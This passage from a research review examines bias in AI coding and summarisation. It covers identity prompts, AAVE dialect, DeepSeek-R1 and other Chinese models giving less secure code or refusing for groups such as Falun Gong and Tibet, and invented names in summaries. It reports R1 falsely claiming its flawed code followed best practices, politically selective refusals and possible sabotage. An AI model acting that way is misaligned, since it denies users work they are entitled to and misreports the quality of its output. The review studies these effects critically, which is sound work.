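With the neutral prompt, Gemini solved 67.6% of the problems. It solved fewer with each of the 18 descriptions, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. The paper reports an average fall of 1.54 points, but the 18 changes it lists average about 1.7. Only the largest fall, for an Indian non-binary developer with one year's experience, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. With this description, Gemini failed 78 problems it had solved with the neutral prompt and solved 40 it had failed.

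By contrast, GPT-OSS solved 36.7% of the problems with the neutral prompt and between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more with each description. All 18 increases were significant.

The effects on style were negligible, as measured by Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and bad habits. A security scanner flagged 40 possible flaws across all of Gemini's programs and 916 across all of GPT-OSS's, with no pattern by how the programmer was described. Competition problems give a model few chances to write insecure code, so these results can't show whether politically sensitive groups receive less secure code in other tasks.

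The paper's abstract also calls the effects on maintainability (how easy code is to understand and change) negligible, but this doesn't match the detailed results for Gemini. The researchers' maintainability index, which falls as programs get longer and more complex, averaged 75.6 with the neutral prompt and 65.8 with a prompt describing a Spanish woman with one year's experience. A randomly chosen program from the neutral set would score higher than one from the other set about three times out of four. For GPT-OSS, no description made a significant difference.

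Gemini's index scores varied mostly with experience rather than gender or nationality. Code for programmers described as having one year's experience averaged 68.2, compared with 72.5 for those with seven years, while scores for women and men with the same nationality and experience differed by about 0.4 on average. The researchers suggest that Gemini wrote wordier, more instructive code for junior developers, which the index would penalise. A beginner might prefer such code. Experience is also arguably a good reason to write code differently, in which case this difference isn't a disparity.

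### Which description, or any description?

Every description lowered Gemini's score and raised GPT-OSS's, so the presence of a description may matter more than its content. Averaging the published changes by attribute supports this.

| Average change from the neutral prompt, in percentage points | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −1.6 | +4.8 |
| Man | −1.5 | +4.2 |
| Non-binary | −1.9 | +4.6 |
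| Brazilian | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| Indian | −1.7 | +4.5 |
| Spanish | −1.2 | +5.2 |
| One year's experience | −2.2 | +4.3 |
| Seven years' experience | −1.1 | +4.8 |

Gemini's scores for women and men differ by 0.1 points, or about one problem in 1,055. GPT-OSS's scores differ by 0.6 points in the opposite direction. Both models did best with Spanish developers and worst with Brazilian ones, and both did better with experienced developers. However, the researchers tested each description only against the neutral prompt, not against the other descriptions.

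The one significant fall in Gemini, for the Indian non-binary developer with one year's experience, is also hard to attribute to identity. That developer had the lowest of the 18 scores in GPT-OSS as well, but an otherwise identical developer with seven years' experience tied for the highest, so being Indian and non-binary can't be a consistent disadvantage there.

All 18 changes have the same sign, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they are all measured against the same neutral run. Each prompt ran only once on each problem, so if the neutral run happened to score a point higher than usual, all 18 descriptions would look a point worse. The researchers did repeat some prompts three times on 30 problems and found no systematic differences between runs, but 30 problems are far too few to detect a shift of one or two points.

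GPT-OSS also often reached its output length limit before it finished reasoning, even after the researchers raised the limit and tried again. They excluded 3,928 of its 20,045 outputs, about a fifth, and three quarters of those were for hard problems. The exclusions included 275 outputs for the neutral prompt and between 177 and 228 for each description.

Much of the improvement could come from the model losing fewer outputs rather than writing better code. The published pass rates correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 1,055, so the missing outputs seem to have counted as failures. With a description, the model solved an average of about 48 more problems than with the neutral prompt and lost about 72 fewer outputs. Among completed outputs, the pass rate was 49.6% with the neutral prompt and about 51% with a description, which reduces the gain from about 4.5 points to about 1.4. This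 comparison is also rough, because the model lost more hard problems with the neutral prompt, leaving an easier set.

A more informative control would be a description unrelated to identity, such as a developer who likes a dark colour scheme. If that also moved Gemini down and GPT-OSS up, the effect would come from adding a description. Several neutral runs would show how much the baseline varies.

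### Measuring the noise floor by shuffling labels

*Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of the variation between identities would arise by chance. The researchers had seven models write 30.73 million Python programs for 542 short problems and ran every program. The prompts used 20 gender labels, 112 countries and 234 occupations to assign the model a persona, so the study doesn't concern the user's identity.

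For each program, the researchers recorded whether it passed its tests and how closely it resembled a reference solution. They measured resemblance with CodeBLEU, which compares the wording of two programs, their structure and how data moves through them. It doesn't measure quality, because a good program can look quite unlike the reference.

If the programs by "bakers" have a slightly different average score from the programs by "pilots", the difference could be luck. The label-shuffling test estimates how large such differences would be if the labels had no effect. For occupations, it works as follows:

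1. Subtract each problem's average score from the score of every program written for that problem. An occupation then can't look bad merely because it had more of the hard problems.
2. Average the adjusted scores for each occupation, and calculate the standard deviation of the 234 averages. This is the observed spread.
3. Shuffle the occupation labels among the programs for the same problem, and calculate the spread again. The labels are now random, so any remaining spread is due to chance.
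4. Repeat the shuffle 1,000 times. The typical shuffled spread is the noise floor, and the share of shuffles with a spread at least as large as the observed one gives the p-value.

The researchers then divide the observed spread by the shuffled spread, so a ratio of 1 means that the labels make no more difference than chance. They also calculate how much spread is left over:

excess spread = √(observed spread² − shuffled spread²)

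If the shuffled spread is larger than the observed one, the excess is zero. The formula uses squares because the squared standard deviations of independent sources of variation add up. Suppose the observed spread is 0.5 points and the shuffled spread is 0.4. The ratio is 1.25, and the excess is √(0.25 − 0.16) = √0.09 = 0.3. Subtracting 0.4 from 0.5 would give 0.1 and understate how much the labels matter.

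### Countries drop out and occupations remain

The test reversed the ranking of the three kinds of persona. Eren and colleagues ran it with seven models on two sets of problems, for 14 combinations in total.

| Resemblance to the reference solution | Combinations where it had the largest raw spread | Median ratio of observed to shuffled spread | Median excess spread, in points | Combinations with a significant effect |
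|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 1 of 14 | 1.29 | 0.141 | 10 of 14 |
| Gender | 1 of 14 | 1.35 | 0.095 | 7 of 14 |
| Country | 12 of 14 | 1.00 | 0.021 | 2 of 14 |

In a typical combination, countries differed no more than random groups of programs would (the median ratio was 1.00). Nationality had the largest raw spread because each country had fewer programs, which makes its average less precise. With a quarter as many programs per label, chance alone would produce twice the spread.

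Occupation had a repeatable effect on the code, but it was too small for a programmer to notice. In all six combinations with complete data and high pass rates, occupation affected program length, with a median excess spread of 0.19 lines. For comments, the median was 0.02 lines.

The persona had less effect on whether programs passed their tests. In those six combinations, occupation did not significantly affect the pass rate. It did in six others of the full 14, but all of these involved Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B or Gemma-4-31B, and the data for Gemma were incomplete. Larger models solved more problems, but model size was not significantly related to how much the code varied by occupation.

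No occupation was consistently at a disadvantage. When the researchers ranked the 234 occupations by pass rate, the median correlation between the rankings from any two combinations was 0.001, so an occupation that did badly in one combination was no more likely than any other to do badly in another. No occupation was in the bottom quarter in at least nine of the 12 combinations. That threshold is strict enough to miss a mild disadvantage, so the near-zero correlation is better evidence.

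The results for gender are harder to interpret, because the prompts with different gender labels also used different generic nouns for a person. When Eren and colleagues grouped the same programs by noun instead of gender, they found significant effects on resemblance in six of 14 combinations, almost as many as the seven for gender, so the models may have been reacting to the wording. Occupations could have the same problem to some extent, since changing "baker" to "pilot" changes a word as well as a persona. The shuffling test can show that outputs vary with the label, but not why. The researchers say that separating the two explanations would require combining every identity with several paraphrases and running each exact prompt repeatedly.

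The same reasoning applies roughly to the 18 developer descriptions. Gemini's 18 pass rates have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Its results with a description differed from those with the neutral prompt on roughly 110 of the 1,055 problems. If results for any two descriptions differ about as often, shuffling the labels would produce a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Subtracting the variances leaves an excess standard deviation of roughly half a point, which is borderline significant. The same estimate for GPT-OSS leaves almost no excess. The descriptions may therefore have slightly different effects on Gemini, but most of the variation between them looks like noise.

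### Requests in African American Vernacular English

Unlike a description of the user, dialect changes the request itself. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, tested the effect of dialect with a benchmark called ReDial. They hired 13 speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to rewrite 1,216 problems from existing tests. Speakers with a background in computer science rewrote the 314 coding problems. One rewritten request ends, "You gotta whip up a Python function to handle this problem." The writers left numbers, function names and sample inputs unchanged, and other people checked that the meaning was the same.

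Across 13 models, the average pass rate on the coding problems fell from 63.2% in Standard English to 56.3% in AAVE, though the models varied widely.

| Coding problems solved | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 81.8% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| Phi-3 Small | 61.5% | 25.2% |

Microsoft's three small Phi-3 models account for about two thirds of the average fall. Without them, the average fall shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9. Results for individual models are also unstable. With a plain request, Claude did better in AAVE than in Standard English, but when Lin and colleagues asked it to think step by step, it solved 77.4% of the problems in Standard English and 73.6% in AAVE.

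ReDial also allows a comparison between tasks, because the models and the dialect stay the same. Performance fell by about 6 points in both maths and logic and by 9 points in planning problems, so the disparity was in the same direction in all four tasks. However, all four have a right answer, and the benchmark includes no stories or summaries, so it can't show whether the disparity extends to open-ended text.

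The gap in coding is smaller in newer models but persists. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, corrected errors in ReDial and tested eight models on it, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 93.6% of the coding problems in Standard English and 90.4% in AAVE. The difference is only about ten of the 313 problems, but it raises the error rate by half. Models did worse in AAVE in 15 of the 16 comparisons and equally well in the other, Llama 70B with reasoning. The average gap was about 3 percentage points.

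The two sets of results aren't fully comparable. Yang appears to have turned the problems into multiple-choice questions, which would test whether a model can recognise a correct program rather than write one. The significance tests also cover all four kinds of problem together, so the evidence for coding comes mainly from the consistency of the results across models.

### Do models react to identity or misunderstand the request?

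A model might solve fewer problems written in AAVE because it associates the dialect with Black users and treats them differently, or because the request is harder for it to understand. Models have more trouble predicting AAVE text. One measure of this is perplexity, which is higher when the next word is harder for a model to predict. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity averaged 9.4 on the Standard English problems and 17.5 on the AAVE ones.

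Lin and colleagues tested whether models did worse in AAVE only because the text was harder to predict. They added typos to the Standard English problems until those were as hard to predict as the AAVE versions. The two larger models in this experiment still did worse on the AAVE versions than on the misspelled ones. Yang similarly found that AAVE reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while typos and translations into other languages reduced it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Both results cover all the ReDial problems, not just coding.

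This rules out the idea that any unusual text does as much damage, but it doesn't show that models react to identity. A dialect also changes a sentence's grammar and idiom, which a typo usually leaves intact. GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and missed the instruction to give the function that name. A program with the wrong function name can fail every test even if its logic is correct.

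The results for the two sources of coding problems in ReDial also suggest a comprehension problem. Scores fell by an average of 3.5 points on problems from HumanEval and 10.6 points on problems from MBPP. HumanEval requests contain a formal line that specifies the function's inputs and output, which the writers did not change. MBPP requests rely more on ordinary sentences to explain the task. Worse service to users whom the models took to be Black would not obviously explain why the gap was three times as large on MBPP. The problems differ in other ways too, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

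Lin and colleagues also told models to rephrase each problem in Standard English before solving it. This generally helped, but models still did worse on the AAVE problems than they had originally done on the Standard English ones. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a model that misunderstands a request will also rephrase it wrongly.

Looking inside the models doesn't help much either. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of nine models, and it told the two dialects apart at least 99% of the time. But the classifier could have relied on grammar alone, without any link to race, as OLMo2 may have done in the study by Tonneau and colleagues.

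Yang also tested ten reward models, which are used in post-training. They scored the same correct answer after the Standard English and AAVE versions of each problem. On average, they scored it slightly higher after Standard English in coding problems, but slightly higher after AAVE in logic and planning problems. This pattern is puzzling because the quality of an identical answer can't explain the differences, and a general bias against AAVE can't explain why their direction changed with the task.

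A direct test would vary dialect and stated identity separately. Researchers could send each coding problem in both dialects, with a note that the user is Black, a note that the user is White, or no note. If only the dialect changed the pass rate, the model would probably be misunderstanding some requests. If the note changed the pass rate for requests in Standard English, misunderstanding the dialect couldn't explain the difference.

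Whatever the cause, someone who writes to a model in AAVE is somewhat more likely to get a program that doesn't work, which is a quality-of-service harm. It is less clear how often this happens in practice, because the writers rewrote entire problems in dialect, and programmers who speak AAVE may use a more technical style when they ask for code.

### Women and men using a coding assistant

Changing a label in a prompt can't capture how people work with a coding tool, including what they ask for and how they check the output. Basha, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* with 19 women and 20 men, all students with Python experience. Each completed one programming task with the AI assistant Windsurf and another with internet searches but no AI.

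Basha and colleagues found no significant gender differences in how correct the programs were, how long they took or how much mental effort people reported. But the study was so small that it had only about a 25% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, the effect size the researchers used to plan it. The gap would have to be large, around 0.9 standard deviations, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

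People took between 8 and 98 minutes to finish a task. After adjusting for the task, the tool and reported effort, the researchers estimated that men finished about 4 minutes sooner, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 minutes sooner to 11 minutes later. The study therefore can't rule out a difference that would matter at work. It also can't separate the model's behaviour from the programmer's, since people wrote their own requests and chose which suggestions to keep.

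## Do politically sensitive groups receive less secure code?

Some Chinese models may write less secure code for groups that the Chinese government opposes, but the evidence is weak. There is stronger evidence that these models sometimes refuse to write code for such groups. In the best-known study, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

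CrowdStrike varied the identity of the organisation the code was for, whereas *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* varied the description of the programmer and found no pattern in security flaws. Their findings therefore don't conflict.

### The CrowdStrike experiment

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. For each task, it varied only the system prompt, using 121 versions. One version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and another added "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan" to the end of that sentence. CrowdStrike ran each combination of task and system prompt five times, so every model received 30,250 prompts. Another language model then scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

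R1 produced vulnerable programs 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no organisation or place, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, which CrowdStrike calls "almost 50%". VentureBeat's headline was *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, but CrowdStrike measured the share of programs that were vulnerable, not the number of bugs.

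In one example, R1 wrote a secure program for PayPal payments when the prompt named no client. When the client was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code and produced invalid PHP, though its output included a claim that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group that didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the page for managing user accounts. Every repeat of the Uyghur prompt produced severe flaws. A football fan club's website had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gave no figures for it and had deliberately packed the Uyghur prompt with sensitive terms.

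### Is the Tibet result more than chance?

Comparing the Tibet prompt with the 19% baseline doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning Tibet, because the prompt also mentions an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs factories and power plants. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* gives a closer baseline. It summarises a September 2025 Washington Post article on CrowdStrike's tests.

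| Who the code was for | Vulnerable or flawed code from R1 |
|---|---|
| No organisation or place | 19% |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% |
| An industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
| An industrial control system for the Islamic State | 42.1% |

If all these figures come from the same experiment, mentioning Tibet accounts for only 4.4 points of the 8.2-point increase, and mentioning an industrial control system accounts for the rest.

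Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 programs per variant. If we treat these as independent, the p-value is about 0.03 for the 8.2-point gap and 0.26 for the 4.4-point gap. Matching the programs by task could make the test more sensitive. CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several variants, including some that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. But it doesn't name its test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. If no variant had any effect, about six of 120 comparisons with the baseline would still be significant at the 5% level, and the worst variant would probably have a rate of about 25%.

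CrowdStrike published few of its results. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that the company picked the most striking ones, because it gave a rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but not for Tibet in general. CrowdStrike can probably calculate the general rate. Its 121 variants fit a design with 13 named organisations on their own, plus every combination of 12 settings and nine places or groups (each count includes "none" as an option). That design would give 3,000 programs that mention Tibet, enough to estimate Tibet's average effect to within about two points.

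The Islamic State result is harder to attribute to chance, but it is weak evidence about the influence of Chinese politics. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* points out that Western models also refuse requests related to terrorism. R1 refused 61% of the Islamic State requests, so the 42.1% presumably covers only the minority that it answered.

The automated judge, which agreed with a human on 91% of 85 programs, is another source of doubt. If it is more likely to rate code as insecure when the code mentions Tibet, the results could show a security gap that doesn't exist. Eighty-five programs spread over 121 variants and several models are too few to check for this.

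CrowdStrike compared R1 with Western models on prompts without trigger words, where Uren gives a rate of insecure code of 16% for one Western model. But CrowdStrike didn't publish how the Western models' rates changed when the prompt mentioned Tibet, and these are the most important missing figures. If those rates also rose by about 8 points, the effect would have little to do with Chinese training. The relevant test is again for an interaction, this time between the model and the client.

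### Refusals

The evidence on refusals is stronger. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always wrote it. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable version of R1, without the filters that DeepSeek might add to its app, so the refusals came from the model itself. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the program in its reasoning, then replied only that it couldn't help. Its reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group".

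This disparity seems to persist from conversation to code, since DeepSeek's models also treat Chinese politics differently in ordinary answers. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. But the tendency varies among DeepSeek's models. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tend to trigger censorship in R1, and found similar censorship at a much lower rate.

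Refusals also complicate the security figures. If R1 refuses the riskiest tasks for Falun Gong and answers the simpler ones, its remaining code could look safer than its code for the full set of tasks would have. Refusing the simpler tasks instead could make the remaining code look less safe.

### An attempt to replicate the result

The main independent attempt at replication failed. A researcher on the AI safety training programme MATS, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches:

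- The first followed CrowdStrike's method, with two of its triggers and a control, 20 tasks and five runs of each.
- The second replaced the five-point score with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw in each task.
- The third tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming in general.
- The fourth used 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

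None found a noticeable difference. In the third, R1 kept solving the problems even for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and started refusing only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

These results are weak evidence against an effect. The first approach produced only 100 programs per condition, so if the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, it would detect the difference only about 28% of the time. The CyberSecEval test would detect it about 64% of the time, so its result counts for more. The baseline was also very different. The judge rated about 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read some of the programs agreed that they were insecure. The replication counted scores of 3 or more as vulnerable, but CrowdStrike doesn't say what threshold it used. gersonkroiz warns that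 the team had no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details.

A replication's results might also depend on which copy of R1 it uses. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers on topics sensitive in China diverged from those of other models, but that answers from a copy hosted by Amazon didn't.

### Newer Chinese models

Two companies have since reported similar effects in newer models, mostly when the code was for American clients. The American consultancy Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 for *What's in America's Code?* (2026), using almost the same prompt template as CrowdStrike. When the code was for an American government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by between 5% and 20%, Kimi K2.5's didn't change and Claude's fell by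 18%. Kimi also had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

Booz Allen's tests don't replicate the Tibet result. They included prompts that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but Booz Allen didn't publish security scores for those prompts. Its result for American clients is also the opposite of CrowdStrike's. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, according to Tom's Hardware.

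The samples were also small. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, partly because of refusals. Spread evenly over five models and 27 clients, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), a study of political censorship, shows how small samples can mislead. Its first screen used eight prompts, so a single changed answer would move the rate by 12.5 percentage points. That screen suggested that many models discriminated, including non-Chinese ones, but in a larger test the effect was concentrated in Chinese models.

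Booz Allen's refusal test has a better control because it paired requests about China with matching requests about Russia, such as a tool for detecting Chinese state hackers and one for detecting Russian state hackers. The highest average refusal rate for the China tasks in Booz Allen's chart is 80%, so Booz Allen can't be literally right that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in all cases.

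Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, reports a more rigorous security test of a small version of Qwen3-Coder. His company, Hirundo, had the model build a web service that stores users' secrets, 190 times for each of several clients, and then attacked the running apps with ready-made exploits instead of relying on an AI judge's opinion. Apps for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for a Chinese one. Apps for a group promoting democracy in Hong Kong were 28% more likely to expose all the stored secrets to anyone with an account.

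The 19% gap is far smaller than Booz Allen's 130%, although the two companies measured different things and compared different clients. With 190 apps per client, a 19% relative increase from a starting rate of 50% would be borderline significant (p ≈ 0.06), while the same relative increase from 70% would be clearly significant. Hirundo measured these gaps on only one kind of app, so they are weak evidence about other software.

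All three companies that found an effect have a commercial interest in it. CrowdStrike sells security products, Booz Allen promotes its ability to test foreign models and calls for a ban on untrusted ones, and Hirundo sells a method for removing political alignment from Chinese models. These interests are a reason to want the full data, though they don't make the results wrong.

### Accident, design or sensitivity to wording?

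CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but it considers an unintended effect more plausible than a deliberate one. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to comply, R1 may have learned to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, and that association could then have affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike suggests that this is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour elsewhere.

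Experiments on emergent misalignment often test the reverse effect, whether training on insecure code leads a model to give harmful answers. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data. The model seemed normal in standard tests but gave more misaligned answers when the system prompt was about coding. This shows that training can have a side effect that appears only when a cue is present, as CrowdStrike's explanation requires. It doesn't show that political training makes code less secure.

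A simpler possibility is that a model does worse work when it comes close to refusing. In one of Booz Allen's tests, MiniMax M2.5 produced reasoning about whether its rules allowed a military request, then complied, but its code was unusually buggy. This is a single case, but researchers could check whether code is less secure when the reasoning before it mentions a sensitive group.

CrowdStrike's examples do not look much like deliberate sabotage. A saboteur would presumably want code that works but hides a subtle flaw, whereas invalid PHP and a missing login are easy to notice. Booz Allen described the flaws it found as well hidden but says it has no proof that anyone introduced them intentionally. Stronger evidence of intent would be the same exploitable flaw recurring across many tasks for particular clients, or training data that paired those clients with flawed programs.

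The effect might also have nothing to do with politics. Irrelevant words can change a model's code, and the descriptions of developers that raised GPT-OSS-120B's pass rate did so regardless of who was described. The Decoder mentions another possible explanation, that good code from places like Tibet may be scarcer in training data. Researchers could test both explanations by replacing Tibet with Bhutan, and Falun Gong with a religious movement that isn't sensitive in China. If code for Bhutan is just as insecure, politics is probably not the cause.

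If political training is the cause, the gap should be largest for the groups a model censors most. It should probably also be larger in Chinese, because *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that six of eight models that answered political questions factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. Booz Allen also ran its tests in Mandarin, but it published findings only for English.

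Hirundo edited Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, the suspected cause of the gaps between clients. The gaps disappeared, and the model still built working apps as often as before on ten other tasks. This supports a link to political training, but any large change to a model might disturb a small gap, so an edit of similar size on an unrelated subject would be a useful control. The result also doesn't show whether the gaps were accidental or deliberate. If Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had deliberately trained the model to write worse code for China's opponents, removing that training would close the gaps too.

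CrowdStrike reports that a smaller version of R1 often showed even stronger biases than the full model. DeepSeek made that version by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's responses. Another possible test is to run the same prompts on Llama before and after that training, which would show whether the gap came from R1. If the gap appeared only afterwards, a shortage of Tibetan code in Llama's original training data couldn't explain it.

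## Do summaries change with the identity of the people they describe?

In tests on news articles and other short texts, changing the gender or background of the people described has had little effect on what models keep in a summary. The differences are clearer in what models add, as names that aren't in the source are usually men's. Summaries of long personal texts, where a model has to leave out much more, have also shown some small differences by race and gender. All these tests vary the identity of the people described, so they don't show whether models write worse summaries for some users than for others.

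### Equal mention or faithfulness to the source?

An article about a men's football club might name nine men and one woman. A short summary that names three of the men but not the woman is fairly faithful to the article, but somebody who reads only such summaries will read mostly about men. Whether the summary is biased therefore depends on whether the standard is faithfulness to the article or balanced coverage of men and women.

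HELM, a benchmark that Liang and colleagues published in 2022, counts male words such as "he" and "son" and female words such as "she" and "daughter" in a model's summaries, and treats an even split as fair. In *Bias in News Summarization*, Steen and Markert (2023) argue that summaries should instead be faithful to the source. To get an even split for the football article, a model would have to play down relevant men or give the woman more prominence than the article does. Steen and Markert therefore accept whatever imbalance the source has and ask only that the summary doesn't amplify it.

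News articles already mention men more often than women. Steen and Markert counted gendered words in two collections of articles that researchers often use to test summaries, and found that 62% were male in the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 74% in the BBC one. Even a program that picks sentences at random will therefore produce summaries that mention men more often.

Steen and Markert demonstrated the problem with four simple programs. They scored each one by the distance between the male share of gendered words in its summaries and a reference share:

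word-count score = |male share in summaries − reference share|

The reference is 50% under equal mention, and the male share in the original articles under faithfulness. These are the results for CNN and the Daily Mail:

| How the program picks sentences | Score against an even split | Score against the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Three at random | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| The first three | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Six from sports articles, one from family articles | 0.26 | 0.14 |
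| Those with the most male words in sports articles and the most female words in family articles | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The openly sexist program in the last row looks the fairest of the four when measured against an even split. Sports articles contain so few female words (14%) that removing some hardly changes the total, while the extra women in family articles bring the overall female share close to 50%.

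When the articles are the reference, the first two programs no longer score as biased, but the third still scores worse than the sexist one. Steen and Markert don't consider the third program biased, because it responds only to the topic. One could object that women still lose coverage when family news gets a sixth of the space that sport gets. Word counts can't settle this because they don't separate the effect of gender from that of topic.

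Earlier work has the same problem. Brown and Shokri reported in 2023 that summaries overrepresented men, but they used documents written by GPT-2, and those documents may themselves have been biased.

Both standards also appear in research on political news. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 models summarise sets of articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Their measures include the gap between the most and least represented leanings in the summary, and the distance between the mix of leanings in the summary and the mix in the articles. If 60% of the articles lean left, a summary with the same proportions does well on the second measure but badly on the first. The models tended to underrepresent centrist views. Which model family looked fairest depended on the measure. Llama 3 came closest to the original mix, while Gemma 3 was better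 at keeping the people, places and organisations named in the articles.

### Who is mentioned, who is invented and what else changes

Steen and Markert define three kinds of bias in summaries. Inclusion bias means that a person's group affects whether the summary mentions them. To measure it, let p₁ be the probability that a summary mentions a person from the group it mentions more often, and p₂ the probability for the other group:

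inclusion score = [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)] − 1

If summaries mention 50% of the men in the articles and 40% of the women, the odds are 1 for men and about 0.67 for women. The ratio is 1.5, so the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means both groups have the same chance of being mentioned. Odds make it easier to compare a model that names many people with one that names few. But because the larger odds are always divided by the smaller, the score can't be negative, and random variation will push a fair model's score slightly above 0.

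Hallucination bias concerns people who appear in the summary but not in the source:

hallucination score = |male share of invented names − 0.5|

The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every invented name belongs to the same gender. It does not depend on how often a model invents names, so a model that invents two men in 10,000 summaries scores the same as one that invents 2,000.

Representation bias is any systematic difference between summaries of similar articles about different groups. Steen and Markert measured it by replacing names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral markers, then having a simple classifier guess whether the article was about men or women. The score is twice the classifier's accuracy minus 1, so guessing at random gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. A high score doesn't necessarily indicate harm, because the difference could be trivial.

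### Swapping the names in 683 news articles

To separate gender from topic, Steen and Markert changed the first names, pronouns and titles of people in 683 articles from the Wall Street Journal and the Chinese news agency Xinhua. They made 20 versions of each article, 13,660 in all, in which half the people were male and half female. In a second set of the same size, everyone in an article had the same gender. The facts stayed the same, so differences in the summaries had to come from the names, pronouns and titles.

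They tested two older summarisation models, BART and Pegasus, each in a version trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles and a version trained on BBC articles. They also tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2.

| | BART and Pegasus | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion score | 0.01–0.03 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Hallucination score | 0.31–0.39 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Representation score | 0.13–0.24 | 0.04–0.09 |
| Share of names in summaries that were invented | 3%–51% | 1%–3% |

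The models mentioned women and men almost equally often. The 95% confidence intervals for their inclusion scores went no higher than 0.11, which corresponds to a gap of at most 2.6 percentage points. The test could also detect a real bias. When Steen and Markert told the middle-sized Llama-2 to focus on the women in each article, its score rose from 0.04 to 0.71, roughly the score it would get if its summaries mentioned 63% of the women and 50% of the men.

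Most of the invented names were male. The middle-sized Llama-2 scored 0.44, which means that 94% of the names it invented were male. The largest Llama-2 was nearly as one-sided, but in 13,660 summaries it invented only 285 people whose gender could be identified, or about one for every 48 summaries. The BBC version of BART invented about one for every eight summaries.

Part of this result probably comes from the test itself. The articles concern real events, and the models often used names from the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. In some cases a model restored a real name that the test had changed. For example, writing "Mikhail" would be a mistake if the altered article gave Gorbachev a different first name, but not with the original article. The names the models added are mostly male because most people in the news at the time were men. When Steen and Markert changed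 the surnames as well, six of the seven models still scored between 0.27 and 0.44, and the middle-sized Llama-2 fell from 0.44 to 0.32, so real names don't fully explain the pattern.

BART and Pegasus made a different and less excusable mistake, sometimes crediting an article to a journalist who had nothing to do with it. The journalist was usually a man who had written for CNN or the BBC. The BBC version of BART named one such writer, Farai Sevenzo, 352 times.

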